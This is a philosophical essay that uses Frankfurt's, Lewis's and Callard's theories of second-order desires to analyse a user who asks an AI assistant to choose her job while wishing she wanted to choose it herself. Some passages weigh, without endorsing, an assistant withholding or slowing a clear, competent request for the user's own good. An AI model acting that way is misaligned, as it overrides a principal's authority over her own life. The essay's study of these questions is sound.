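# Second-order desires and requests that AI take over one's decisions

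## A request to hand over a decision, and the wish not to want to

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Examples include a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes and a lapsed pianist's wish to feel like practising again. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of the human will. They now bear on the design of AI assistants, because people ask these systems to make decisions for them, and a person can sincerely ask for this while wishing they wanted to decide for themselves.

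Suppose Mira is looking for a new job and asks an AI assistant with access to her email and job-site accounts to decide which jobs she applies for and which offer she takes. In the same message, she writes that she wishes she wanted to work it out herself. She means both. She wants the assistant to decide and would be annoyed if it declined, but she would also like to be someone who finds choosing a career interesting, and she knows she currently isn't.

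Some facts about Mira need to be fixed, because leaving any of them open would make the case too easy to settle. The choice affects only her own life, so no partner would have to move and no children would change schools. If someone else had a stake, the assistant might hold back for that person's sake. Mira is competent, meaning she could make the decision if she had to, and she is informed about the jobs and about what she is handing over. The assistant would choose at least as well as Mira would, by her own standards. That last assumption is generous to the assistant, but most worries about letting software pick one's job are that it would pick badly, and those worries would distract from the question of what Mira wants.

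Real users come fairly close to this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of language models, describes one user who asked an AI to score career options numerically and advise on whether to stay in a programme. Another sent more than 50 messages over several weeks, including 15 about career decisions, 12 about relationships, 10 about daily activities and at least five about basic self-care. The study presents both as examples of people whose capacity to decide has shrunk and who override their own judgment. Mira's case is harder because she hands over only one decision and could make it herself. If she couldn't, an assistant would have a reason for caution whatever she wished she wanted.

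### What Mira is asking for

Mira is the assistant's *principal*: the person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word this way and keeps principals apart from people whose interests merely count. A recruiter who writes to Mira has interests that the assistant should respect, but no standing to tell it what to do. (The company whose app Mira uses would normally be a principal as well. Her case leaves it out.)

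Mira is making a *delegation request*, a request that the assistant make a decision rather than inform or advise her about it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses a different standard, counting it as delegation when someone adopts an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or little thought. By that standard, Mira could delegate without asking to, by requesting a recommendation and following it after only a glance. A delegation request is an explicit instruction, so the assistant has to comply with it, refuse it or find something in between.

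Mira is handing over the choice of employer as well as the work of applying. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might take on, including searching for jobs, filling out applications and preparing for interviews. They separate execution, or how much of the task the AI performs, from authority, or who has the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to get approval before confirming any. Mira could have made a similar arrangement, with the assistant filling in forms while she chose among the employers.

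The survey's respondents wanted the AI to do "the entire amount" of a task in only 15.0% of all answers and 11.1% of answers about workplace tasks. These figures don't estimate how many people would do what Mira does, because the tasks were hypothetical and someone can have an AI fill out an entire application form without letting it decide whether to apply.

### Three people she could be confused with

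The assistant might suspect that Mira has phrased her request badly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI that follows a person's instructions from one that follows the person's intentions. He illustrates the difference with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, though it was not what he wanted. A job-seeker could make a smaller version of this mistake by typing "pick a job for me" when he only wanted a shortlist, and one clarifying question would clear it up. The same question would not help with Mira, because she meant both that the assistant should decide and that she wishes she wanted to do it herself.

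Mira is already well informed, so her conflict doesn't come from a missing fact. A man might, by contrast, hand over a decision because he thinks it depends on pension rules he can't follow, when it really depends on how much he minds a long commute. Once this is explained to him, he takes the decision back. For cases like his, Gabriel describes the option of aligning the AI with what a person would want if rational and informed. But even more facts might not bring Mira's two desires into line. Gabriel notes, following Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, and wanting someone else to choose one's job could be such an end.

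Later regret is the easiest of the three to confuse with her situation. Suppose someone hands over the choice in March without a second thought, and by September wishes he had made it himself. His conflict is between an earlier self and a later one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reviews work that treats people this way, including Jon Elster's 1985 reading of weakness of will as a collective action problem among a person's different selves. An assistant helping him would have to predict how likely the regret is, then decide how much the September self should count in March.

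Mira's conflict is already complete when she presses send. Even if the job turns out splendidly and she never regrets anything, she still wished, when she asked, that she didn't want to. The man in the September case had no such wish in March.

The two topics are related. The same review describes George's 2001 theory of welfare, which uses second-order preferences to assess a person whose first-order preferences change. George argues that most changes in preference happen at the first level. If that is right, a wish like Mira's might predict regret fairly well. The wish would still differ from regret, and an assistant that treated it only as a forecast would miss what she told it about the present.

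Calling Mira's preferences inconsistent would also misdescribe her case. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses what an assistant should do when a user's preferences conflict, and treats the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in the field. But in the standard picture of inconsistency, the two desires are about the same thing, as when someone wants to live in Lisbon and also wants to live in Oslo. One of Mira's desires is about who picks the job and the other is about what she herself wants, so she can hold both without being inconsistent.

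### Trying to do what she wants

The terms for this difference come from Frankfurt, and Pomona College course notes on his paper summarize his definitions. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, such as Mira's desire for the assistant to choose the job. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire, such as Mira's desire to want to choose for herself. Writers on AI sometimes call a second-order desire a meta-preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites Frankfurt for the idea and gives the example of people with sexist or racist instincts they wish they didn't have.

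Because Mira has two desires, "do what Mira wants" is no longer a clear instruction. This complicates a well-known definition of a well-behaved AI, which uses almost the same words. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property *intent alignment*, a narrower name that avoids confusion with broader uses of "alignment".

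The important word is "trying". Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such a person can mishear an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. In his example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because A was aiming at whatever H wants and was wrong about what that was. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants". On the *de re* reading, A would have to be aiming at the thing H in fact wants, the oranges. Better knowledge would make A more useful but not more aligned.

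The definition also covers asking questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask H about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

Christiano concedes that "trying" is unclear when applied to a machine. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer a system's motives directly from the objective its training optimised, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that people aim to maximise their reproductive fitness because evolution selected for it. Even if we grant that Mira's assistant is trying, the difficulty in her case remains.

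Suppose one assistant picks the jobs, sends the applications and accepts an offer for Mira. Another holds off and proposes to take her through the decision a piece at a time, hoping that she will come to want to make it. Either could be trying to do what Mira wants, and it is unclear whether one of them has made a mistake. In the fruit example, the apples were a mistake because H preferred oranges, and a simple question would have revealed that. Mira has already said that she wants to hand over the decision and that she wishes she didn't want to. Christiano's definition does not settle which of these desires an assistant should act on. He called the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and made clarifying it part of the alignment problem. The phrase has several possible readings, which imply different answers in her case.

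Mira's request raises two questions. If an assistant's job is to do what she intends, which of her desires should it follow? And how could it tell which desire is which? Mira was unusually explicit about hers, but without her last sentence, her request would be word for word the same as one from someone entirely happy to have the assistant choose.

### Assistants that act

An assistant that only gives advice can partly avoid the question of which desire to follow. If it recommends a job, Mira still has to decide whether to act on the recommendation, and her wish to be a person who decides can have an effect at that point. Current systems can remove that step. Wheeler and colleagues treat delegating a whole task as different from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out the actions, and they point to agents that already book travel and complete payments. If an agent accepts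 a job offer on Mira's behalf, she doesn't get that second chance to decide before the offer is accepted.

Developers therefore have to decide how their AIs should respond in cases like hers, and their guidance so far gives reasons both for and against doing as she asks. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, which favours doing as Mira asks. It also accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection, but distinguishes cases where someone has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities. Mira's wish comes close to such a desire, but wanting to want to choose is not quite the same as wanting to get better at choosing. Anthropic also tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Mira's request is clear, even though her desires conflict.

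Researchers can't yet say how many people delegate decisions to AI while wishing they didn't want to, because they don't know how many delegate at all. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno judge the evidence insufficient to determine how widespread delegation is, since most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe what people actually rely on.

In a suggestive result from the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents who worried more that automating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to automate less of it. The effect was small, about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of worry, compared with 0.47 for each extra point of trust in the AI. This average describes people whose worries have some influence on their choices. Mira might well report the worry and still ask for full automation, and cases like hers would not be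 visible in the average. Worry about a duller life is also only a rough proxy for a wish to want something else.

This also matters more broadly, for AI safety. Some arguments for expecting a good outcome from powerful AI assume that if the systems try to do what people want, people who want to keep running their own affairs will be able to. Whether that holds for a whole society is a big question, but it needs a qualification even for one person. Mira could get a good job from an assistant that always tried to do what she wanted, and still end up with less control over her own life than she wishes she wanted.

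## Frankfurt's account of desires about desires

Frankfurt set out his account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt started by asking what makes someone a person, though philosophers mostly discuss the paper as a theory of freedom. In his view, a non-human could in principle be a person, and a human being could fail to be one.

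Frankfurt thought that only humans can want to have different desires. He didn't think reasoning and choosing set humans apart, because some animals also appear to deliberate and make decisions. A dog may want both to go out and to stay by the fire, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't wish it cared less about the fire.

### From wanting to willing

Frankfurt uses "want" broadly. People can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing they want it, and while wanting something else more. In this sense, Mira has several first-order desires about her job search. She wants the assistant to choose, she wants a decent salary and a free Saturday, and she may also have a weak desire to choose for herself.

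Her *will*, in Frankfurt's sense, is whichever of these desires moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. A desire that merely inclines her doesn't count, and neither does an intention. Suppose Mira resolved on Monday to spend Saturday reading job adverts so that she could make the choice herself, but on Saturday she sent the assistant her message instead. Her will was to hand over the choice, despite her earlier intention.

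Second-order desires come in two kinds. Someone may want only to have a certain desire, as a therapist in Frankfurt's paper wants to feel a craving for a drug without taking it. Or someone may want a certain desire to be their will, the desire that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. His example is a man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to motivate him. If some other desire moves him instead, he doesn't have the will he wants, even though he still has the desire to work.

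Frankfurt argues that nobody can coherently want a desire to be effective unless they already have that desire to some degree. (He allows for possible odd exceptions, such as an admirer who wants to act on whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what it is.) So if Mira's wish is a second-order volition, she already has some desire to choose her own job, but a competing desire is stronger. We can't tell from her message whether she has any desire to choose, but for now I will assume she does.

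Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, make someone a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*. His examples are very young children and all animals that have desires, and he thinks some adults may be wantons too. He concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary to withhold the word "person" from a creature that has second-order desires but no second-order volitions. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires is the strongest.

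Frankfurt also sets no standard for what a second-order volition should be based on. It is a preference about what one's will should be. This preference need not be a moral judgment, and a person can form it capriciously. So the account does not imply that choosing one's own job is better than having an assistant choose it.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates all this with three drug addicts. They have the same physiological condition, and each of them inevitably takes the drug.

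The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition for the desire to refrain to determine what he does. Frankfurt uses him to make sense of people's puzzling claim that they acted against their will when their own desire made them act. Both desires are literally the addict's, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving, which he can then describe as a force other than himself. Frankfurt calls this siding *identification*, an idea he reworked in later papers.

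The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires as the unwilling addict, but he has no preference about which prevails. He will be partly dissatisfied either way, because he wants both things. But without that preference, he can't win or lose the struggle as the unwilling addict can. The case is meant to show that inner conflict alone doesn't give someone a point of view on their own will.

The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. His desire for the drug moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, so Frankfurt calls the desire overdetermined. Frankfurt uses this example to separate freedom of the will from responsibility.

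### Acting freely without a free will

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do. Frankfurt defines freedom of the will by analogy, as the freedom to have the will one wants. Either can exist without the other. An animal may be free to run wherever it likes but have no freedom of the will. Conversely, if the assistant has crashed and Mira doesn't know, she has lost some freedom of action because she can't delegate anything to it, but her will is as free as it was before. Likewise, an assistant that refused her request would take away one of her options without directly changing which desire she acts on when she has the choice.

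Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, breaks Frankfurt's definition of free will into three conditions. A person's will is free if they have second-order volitions, if the desire that moves them doesn't conflict with those volitions, and if that desire moves them because of those volitions. The last condition means that if they had wanted a different will, they would have had one. The wanton addict fails the first condition because he has no second-order volitions. The unwilling addict has them but fails the second, because the desire that moves him conflicts with them. The willing addict has the will he wants but fails the third, because he would have had the same will even if he had wanted a different one.

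The willing addict's case shows that a person can be content with their will without it being free. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan says Frankfurt is commonly misread as holding that contentment is enough to make the will free. Her own example is a smoker who is happy to be one but whose craving would have made her smoke even if she had not been.

Greenspan also notes that free will doesn't require the conflict to disappear. When she was trying to give up smoking, she would have been satisfied to stop even if she still wanted to smoke, and she thinks Frankfurt could have granted that she had free will in that case. Mira could likewise have the will she wants and still be tempted to let the assistant choose, as long as she acted on her desire to choose for herself.

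Frankfurt denies that people are morally responsible only for what they do with a free will. The willing addict takes the drug freely, and even "of his own free will", although his will is not free. For Frankfurt, people act of their own free will when they do what they want because they want to, out of a desire they want to act on. Their will is free only if they could also have had a different will.

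Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that theories of responsibility that usually agree can disagree about the two addicts. Neither addict controls what he does, so a theory that bases responsibility on control should treat them alike. A theory that bases it on whether an action expresses the person's self can hold the willing addict responsible and excuse the unwilling one. Frankfurt reached this latter verdict, and Sripada defends it.

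In Frankfurt's account, more than one person can be fully responsible for the same thing. If two people flick two switches at the same moment, and either switch would have turned on the light, he holds each of them fully responsible for its going on. He says the same about a willing addict and someone who deliberately got him addicted. By this reasoning, if a company designed an assistant so that its users couldn't stop delegating, the company and a user who was glad of this could both be fully responsible for the user's handing over a decision.

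### Five job-seekers

Frankfurt's distinctions apply to delegation without much adjustment. Imagine five people looking for work, each with access to the same assistant as Mira.

| Person | What they want | What they want to want | What they do | Is their will free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted delegator | The assistant to choose the job | To act on that desire | Hand over the choice | Yes, if they would have acted on a different desire had they wanted to |
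| Unwilling delegator | The assistant to choose and, less strongly, to choose for themselves | To act on the desire to choose for themselves | Hand over the choice | No, because they don't have the will they want |
| Wanton delegator | The assistant to choose, perhaps along with some desire to choose for themselves | They have no preference about which desire they act on | Hand over the choice | No, because there is no will that they want to have |
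| Compulsive but willing delegator | The assistant to choose, so strongly that no other desire could win | To act on that desire | Hand over the choice | No, because they would have the same will even if they wanted a different one |
| Reluctant decider | To choose for themselves and, less strongly, to let the assistant choose | To act on the desire to let go | Keep making every choice | No, because they don't have the will they want |

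Mira is the unwilling delegator, as long as she does have some desire to choose and wants to act on it.

Most people who hand a decision to an assistant have probably never asked themselves whether they want to be moved by the desire to do so, but that alone doesn't make them wantons. Frankfurt says that people's wills can match their second-order volitions without any forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind is simply kind. Unlike a wanton, a delegator who has never considered the question might still mind a great deal if something else moved them, such as a fear of rejection letters.

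A person can also be a wanton about only one thing. Greenspan describes a smoker who has no inclination to control her smoking but is generally able to reflect on her desires and control herself. She is still a person and still responsible for smoking. Similarly, someone might not care which desire leads him to let an AI assistant make his career decisions, but care very much whether he treats his children out of love or irritation.

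The reluctant decider is included because readers could conclude from the other four cases that the problem is delegating. She compares pension schemes at midnight and rewrites every cover letter the assistant drafts, but wishes she could bring herself to leave some of it alone. Although she makes all her own decisions, on Frankfurt's account her will is no freer than Mira's.

She is also the only one of the five the assistant could identify by her behavior. The other four can all send it the same message, "Decide which jobs I apply for and which offer I take." They differ in what they want to want and in what would have happened if they had wanted something else, but they needn't mention either in the message.

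Mira volunteered an extra sentence, and if the assistant takes her at her word, it has some reason to think she isn't wholehearted. But extra sentences don't always help, because a wholehearted delegator and a compulsive but willing one could both sincerely add that they are glad to leave the choice to the assistant. They differ in whether they would still have acted on the desire to delegate if they had wanted not to act on it, and they may not know that themselves.

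### Most delegation is convenient

The comparison is weak because the addicts' desire is stronger than Mira's. Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts can't resist theirs. Mira hands over her job search because it is tedious and the assistant is good at it, and if the assistant were unavailable for a month, she would presumably do it herself, though reluctantly.

Frankfurt's picture of addiction may not fit most addicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reviews evidence that people with addictions respond to incentives. They avoid using drugs when a police officer is beside them, they turn drugs down for fairly modest rewards, and many stay sober for days or weeks at a time. People asked to rate the strength of their desire for a drug almost never choose the top of the scale.

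Some philosophers therefore say only that such desires are very hard to resist. But getting up early for work is hard too, and nobody thinks that excuses staying in bed. Because so many people with addictions quit, relapse and go through costly treatment to quit again, the same entry also rejects the idea that they are in full control. The unwilling addict is best read as a thought experiment, whatever the truth about addiction.

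Research on AI use gives even less reason to assume compulsion. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often fail to distinguish compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Most of the scales take their criteria from research on behavioural addictions such as gaming, so they tend to rest on the assumption that heavy AI use works the same way. A high score on such a scale is weak evidence that someone like Mira couldn't have done otherwise.

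*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* treats loss of control as a separate dimension, to distinguish addiction from heavy use. A student can rely on AI intensively for one project without being dependent. The sign of lost control is continuing to use AI despite conflicts with other duties, or after recognising that the returns are diminishing. Mira's single request is not evidence of either.

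The closest thing to testimony from unwilling delegators comes from *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent. Participants associated dependence with handing over decisions, among other things. Yet the typical member of the dependent group disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and disagreed as strongly as the scale allowed that losing access would be unbearable. The group strongly agreed that chatbots made their lives easier.

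One of these users described turning to chatbots too quickly while knowing that it would probably be good to do the work. This fairly describes an unwilling delegator, though it suggests haste more than compulsion. Another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision, which is closer to Frankfurt's addict. These answers don't show how common either condition is, because they are short written responses and people can misjudge how strong their own desires are.

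The amount people would pay to delegate a task is another rough guide to how strong these desires are. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted AI to do more of a task when they expected it to save them money. The median respondent said they would make a one-time payment of $15 for an AI service that helped with a task at work, and over a quarter of all answers, across every kind of task, were zero. The questions were hypothetical, and a few people named very large sums. Still, someone who would rather do a task themselves than pay $50 to be rid of it can resist their desire to delegate it.

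There are possibilities besides compulsion and convenience. The encyclopedia entry describes Sripada's proposal that many people with addictions have trouble controlling their distorted impressions, rather than the desire for the drug itself. On this account, they see themselves as inadequate, underrate their ability to cope without the drug and overrate the relief it will bring. One young adult in the study by Milton and colleagues felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing "logically" that they could learn new things without one. A person in that state might resist the desire to delegate fairly easily if they believed in their own ability, but find that belief very hard to sustain.

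### If Mira could have resisted

Suppose, then, that convenience is the whole explanation and that Mira could have acted on her desire to choose. Because of his craving, the unwilling addict didn't have the will he wanted and couldn't have had it. Mira also lacks the will she wants, but she could have had it, so it would be wrong to call her a helpless bystander to her own desires.

Whether Mira's will is free is then less clear than the table suggests, because Frankfurt offers two tests that may give different answers in her case. He says the unwilling addict's lack of freedom is shown by the fact that his will is not the one he wants, which is also true of Mira. But he also explains freedom of the will as being free to make either a given desire or some other desire one's will, and by that definition Mira may have had a free will and failed to use it. The addict fails both tests, so his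 case doesn't show which to use when they disagree.

Stump applies the stricter test to a case much like Mira's. A superstitious lecturer wants to leave a room to teach his class, but a black cat is asleep above the door. He struggles with his fear, gives up and stays. Stump counts his will as unfree in Frankfurt's sense, because his own desires are the obstacle, but notes that most of us would still blame him for missing the class. Mira's will is also unfree by that standard, but this no longer implies that she had no choice.

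In the table's other rows, the reluctant decider's case changes just as Mira's does. The compulsive but willing delegator disappears as a separate case, because someone who endorses a desire they could have resisted is a wholehearted delegator. The wanton delegator's case stays the same, because their lack of second-order volitions doesn't depend on how strong their desires are.

A person with a resistible desire can also plan, which Frankfurt's addict could not do. Greenspan recalls that some of her early attempts to give up smoking failed because she felt she had to smoke to write. Sometimes she resolved not to smoke and gave in halfway through a paper. After enough of these defeats, she might instead decide before starting a paper that she would smoke until it was finished. She thinks she would be responsible either way, for giving in if she had resolved not to smoke and for her priorities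 if she had decided in advance to smoke. The sensible course, in her view, is to put off quitting without coming to accept oneself as a smoker.

Mira could have reached her request by either route, and she would send the assistant the same two sentences in both cases. She may have meant to read the adverts and given in on Saturday morning. Or she may have decided that this is a bad month for learning to enjoy career decisions, and chosen to hand this one over and work on the wish later. In that case she is, for the moment, acting on the desire she has decided to act on, even though she would still like to have different desires.

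## Wishing one wanted something without wanting that wish to win

Mira is an unwilling delegator only if she already has some desire to choose her own job and wants that desire to move her. Her message doesn't establish either. She wrote that she wishes she wanted to work it out herself, but people can wish for a desire they don't have and wouldn't want to act on if they had it.

In the paper that Watson reprinted, Frankfurt describes a therapist who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. So he wants a genuine craving, which would incline him to take the drug, and not just the sensations that go with one. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and at the moment he may have no inclination to. If he expects the craving to come, he may sensibly make sure beforehand that he can't give in to it.

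A dose of the drug would satisfy nothing that the therapist now wants. Likewise, giving the decision back to Mira might do nothing for her wish, because she would have a job to choose and still wouldn't want to make the choice. An assistant that took "I wish I wanted to decide" to mean "I want to decide" would be making the same mistake as a colleague who overheard the therapist and brought him the drug.

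Frankfurt thought wishes like the therapist's were somewhat affected, and for the rest of the paper he used "wants to want" only for second-order volitions. An assistant can't assume that its users follow this convention.

### What Mira might mean

Her wish may be a second-order volition. She keeps going back to two job adverts she bookmarked, and she would like to act on that slight interest rather than on her desire to be rid of the whole business. If so, her request comes from a desire she would rather not act on, and an assistant that carries it out helps to fulfil that desire. She has still made the request, so this doesn't show that the assistant should refuse.

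Or she may be like the therapist. She is bored when her friends talk about their careers all evening, and she would like to feel some of what they feel, but she doesn't want to spend her own evenings comparing employers. In that case, her request doesn't conflict with her wish. She might even want the assistant to hurry, so that the applications are out before the new interest starts taking up her time.

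People also say "I wish I were like that" when they only mean that they admire someone. Many people admire marathon runners without wanting to want to train. Mira's brother enjoys reading the small print of pension schemes, and she admires him for it. If that is all she means, her remark gives the assistant no extra reason to hesitate over her request.

Mira might also say the same thing out of guilt. Suppose her father believes that adults should choose their own work, and she feels she is letting him down. The guilt would stop if she wanted to decide, but also if he changed his mind. In that case, her request reflects what she wants done about the job, while her last sentence reflects how she feels about being seen to ask. Taking the decision back might relieve her guilt without giving her anything else she wants.

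Finally, she may be trying to become someone who cares about such choices. Her present desire to choose may be too faint for her to expect it to win this week. Yet her request could still work against that aim, because making the choice herself may be part of how she would come to care.

Mira could mean several of these at once, and her second-order desires may also conflict with each other. Perhaps she wishes she cared about choosing and also wishes she could hand over her decisions without worrying. Frankfurt points out that someone with such an unresolved conflict may have no second-order volition, since they have no settled preference about which desire should move them. Mira would then fit the definition of a wanton delegator, even though she has thought about her desires much more than most people do.

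### Does she value deciding?

The philosopher David Lewis offered a definition that seems to let us infer Mira's values directly from her wish. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value something, he says, is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means that we imagine the thing as vividly and completely as we can.

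The first part of this answer fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He desires the drug, but it would be odd to say that he values it, and Lewis's definition explains why. The definition also seems to imply that Mira values deciding, because she desires to desire it.

The therapist is a counterexample to this. He desires to desire the drug, but he doesn't value taking it. He values understanding his patients, and he wants the craving as a means to that. A defender of the definition could restrict it to desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. This would exclude the therapist, and also Mira if she only wants to know what her friends are so excited about.

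Guilt is a harder test for the repaired definition. In the simple version, Mira wants the desire only because it would stop her feeling bad about her father, so the definition correctly implies that she values his good opinion rather than deciding. The Experimental Philosophy Blog has a more extreme case of the same kind. Sandra is averse to heroin, but many of her friends use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and join in. She wants to fit in, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she values heroin.

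But Mira may have stopped thinking about her father years ago and still feel guilty, so that she now simply feels she ought to want to choose. She may then want the desire for its own sake, in which case even the repaired definition implies that she values deciding. The philosopher Agnes Callard would disagree. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), she separates valuing something from judging that one ought to value it. A feminist might conclude that her values commit her to caring about some form of activism, but remain indifferent to it. For Callard, this woman doesn't value the activism yet, because valuing also involves feeling and motivation. Callard adds that judging that one ought to feel something doesn't even tend to produce the feeling.

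I think Callard is closer to how people use the word. We would hesitate to say that someone values opera if she is bored at every performance, however much she wishes she weren't. But the assistant wouldn't learn much more about Mira by settling this. If valuing deciding is the same as desiring to desire it, then "Mira values deciding" adds nothing to what she already wrote. If valuing takes more than that, what she wrote doesn't show that she values deciding.

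Lewis's condition of imaginative acquaintance is more useful, because Mira could try to meet it. She could imagine the choice in detail, including the evenings spent comparing offers, the awkward call to the employer she turns down, and the first morning in a job she picked. She could also imagine that her father never finds out who chose. If the wish faded, that would be some evidence that under ideal conditions she wouldn't value deciding, even if she counts as valuing it now. It wouldn't settle whether deciding is a value, since Lewis's definition is about what "we" would value, and he treats who "we" are as a question his theory has to answer.

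In the same symposium, Smith (1989) defended a theory of moral rightness that relies on reasoning where Lewis relies on imagination. On this view, an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating by principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. Smith contrasts morality with etiquette. People who care about etiquette may avoid someone who doesn't, but he thinks they don't really believe that person has made a mistake. Mira could ask whether her father's expectation is more like a moral requirement or a rule about thank-you letters. If it is more like the rule, she may have disappointed him without making a mistake.

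### Working toward a value she can't yet see

If Mira has never enjoyed choosing a job, she may not be able to imagine what there is to enjoy. Callard's account of *aspiration* is about people in this position. According to Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019), Callard defines aspiration as the rational process by which we work to care about something new, and she is interested in people who only partly understand what they are trying to care about.

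Her main example is a pair of students in a music class who both want a good grade. One doesn't mind whether he comes to appreciate music. The other, the aspirant, would refuse any shortcut that got her the grade without helping her appreciate music. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class, and she promises herself chocolate for reaching the end of a symphony, which someone who loved music wouldn't need to do.

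It is puzzling how this can be rational. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values that a person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it through luck or outside influence and can't take credit for it. Callard responds by reversing the usual direction of authority. The aspirant has an inkling of the value, knows that her grasp of it is poor, and measures herself against the person she hopes to become rather than laying down rules for her future self. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) calls the reasons the aspirant acts on *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate an appreciation she doesn't yet have.

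If Mira is an aspirant, she suspects that people who choose their own work get something out of choosing that she is missing, and she can't say what it is. Callard thinks an aspirant has to act before she fully understands what she is doing, because acting is how she learns what the value is. So making the decision may be how Mira would come to want to make it, and an assistant that decides for her removes that means, even if it finds her a wonderful job.

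Callard thinks aspirants depend on teachers, friends and mentors, who assist the aspirant's own activity but don't replace it. She contrasts this with medicine, where a patient can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor because she knows she wants to be cured and doesn't need to do the curing herself. An aspirant can't leave the learning to a mentor, because the learning is what she is after. The help she needs is more like an adult's hand on a child's bicycle, pressing less and less as the child finds her balance.

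Mira's case assumes that the assistant would choose at least as well as she would by her own standards. Aspiration also complicates this assumption, because an aspirant hopes to outgrow some of her present standards. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can help with many decisions, for instance by prompting someone torn between two options to reflect on what they truly want. But he thinks it can't make a choice rational when the person can't know, even in principle, which option has the highest expected value for them. Choosing a job isn't always like that, but if the choosing itself would change what Mira cares about, matching the job to her current preferences would leave out part of what matters.

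Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He once detested running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. These ordinary desires were enough to get him running, and over time he came to love running for its own sake. He had reasons to run at every stage, though the reasons changed. He may well be right, but his story supports the same practical conclusion about Mira, because he came to love running by doing it himself, and having someone else run for him wouldn't have helped.

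His story also suggests why the method might fail for her. He stopped hating running partly because it became easier with practice. Someone who changes jobs every five years gets little practice at choosing them, and might find the tenth evening of job adverts as dreary as the first. Callard accepts that some people try to see the value in something and never manage it.

### What would count against calling her an aspirant

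The obvious evidence that Mira is not an aspirant is that she has only expressed a wish. Callard says that an aspirant doesn't merely hope or wish that she will one day appreciate something, but works at it. Mira would look more like an aspirant if she had asked friends how they chose their jobs, or had started making smaller decisions that she used to avoid. Her request is also some evidence against it, since a student who wants to love music would go to the concert herself instead of sending somebody else. The request isn't conclusive, because aspirants get tired and give in to temptations, among which Callard lists television and naps. Mira may also be practising on other decisions and have chosen to leave this one out.

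It would count against her in a different way if she already understood what was good about choosing and lacked only the inclination. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*, and gives the example of someone who joins a gym because they already value their health and expect to develop a taste for exercise. Someone like this needs to build a habit, not discover a new value. She might still need the practice, but if a pill could give her the inclination, she could take it without losing anything she was looking for.

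Getting the idea from other people wouldn't count against Mira. In the Miller's Book Review interview *Philosophy Not Working for You?*, Callard says that no aspiration is fully authentic and that all aspirants are in some way "pretentious". Aspirants borrow their ideals before they can appreciate them. So guilt and aspiration can both begin with a disapproving father, and the difference is whether Mira has become curious about choosing or only wants to stop feeling bad.

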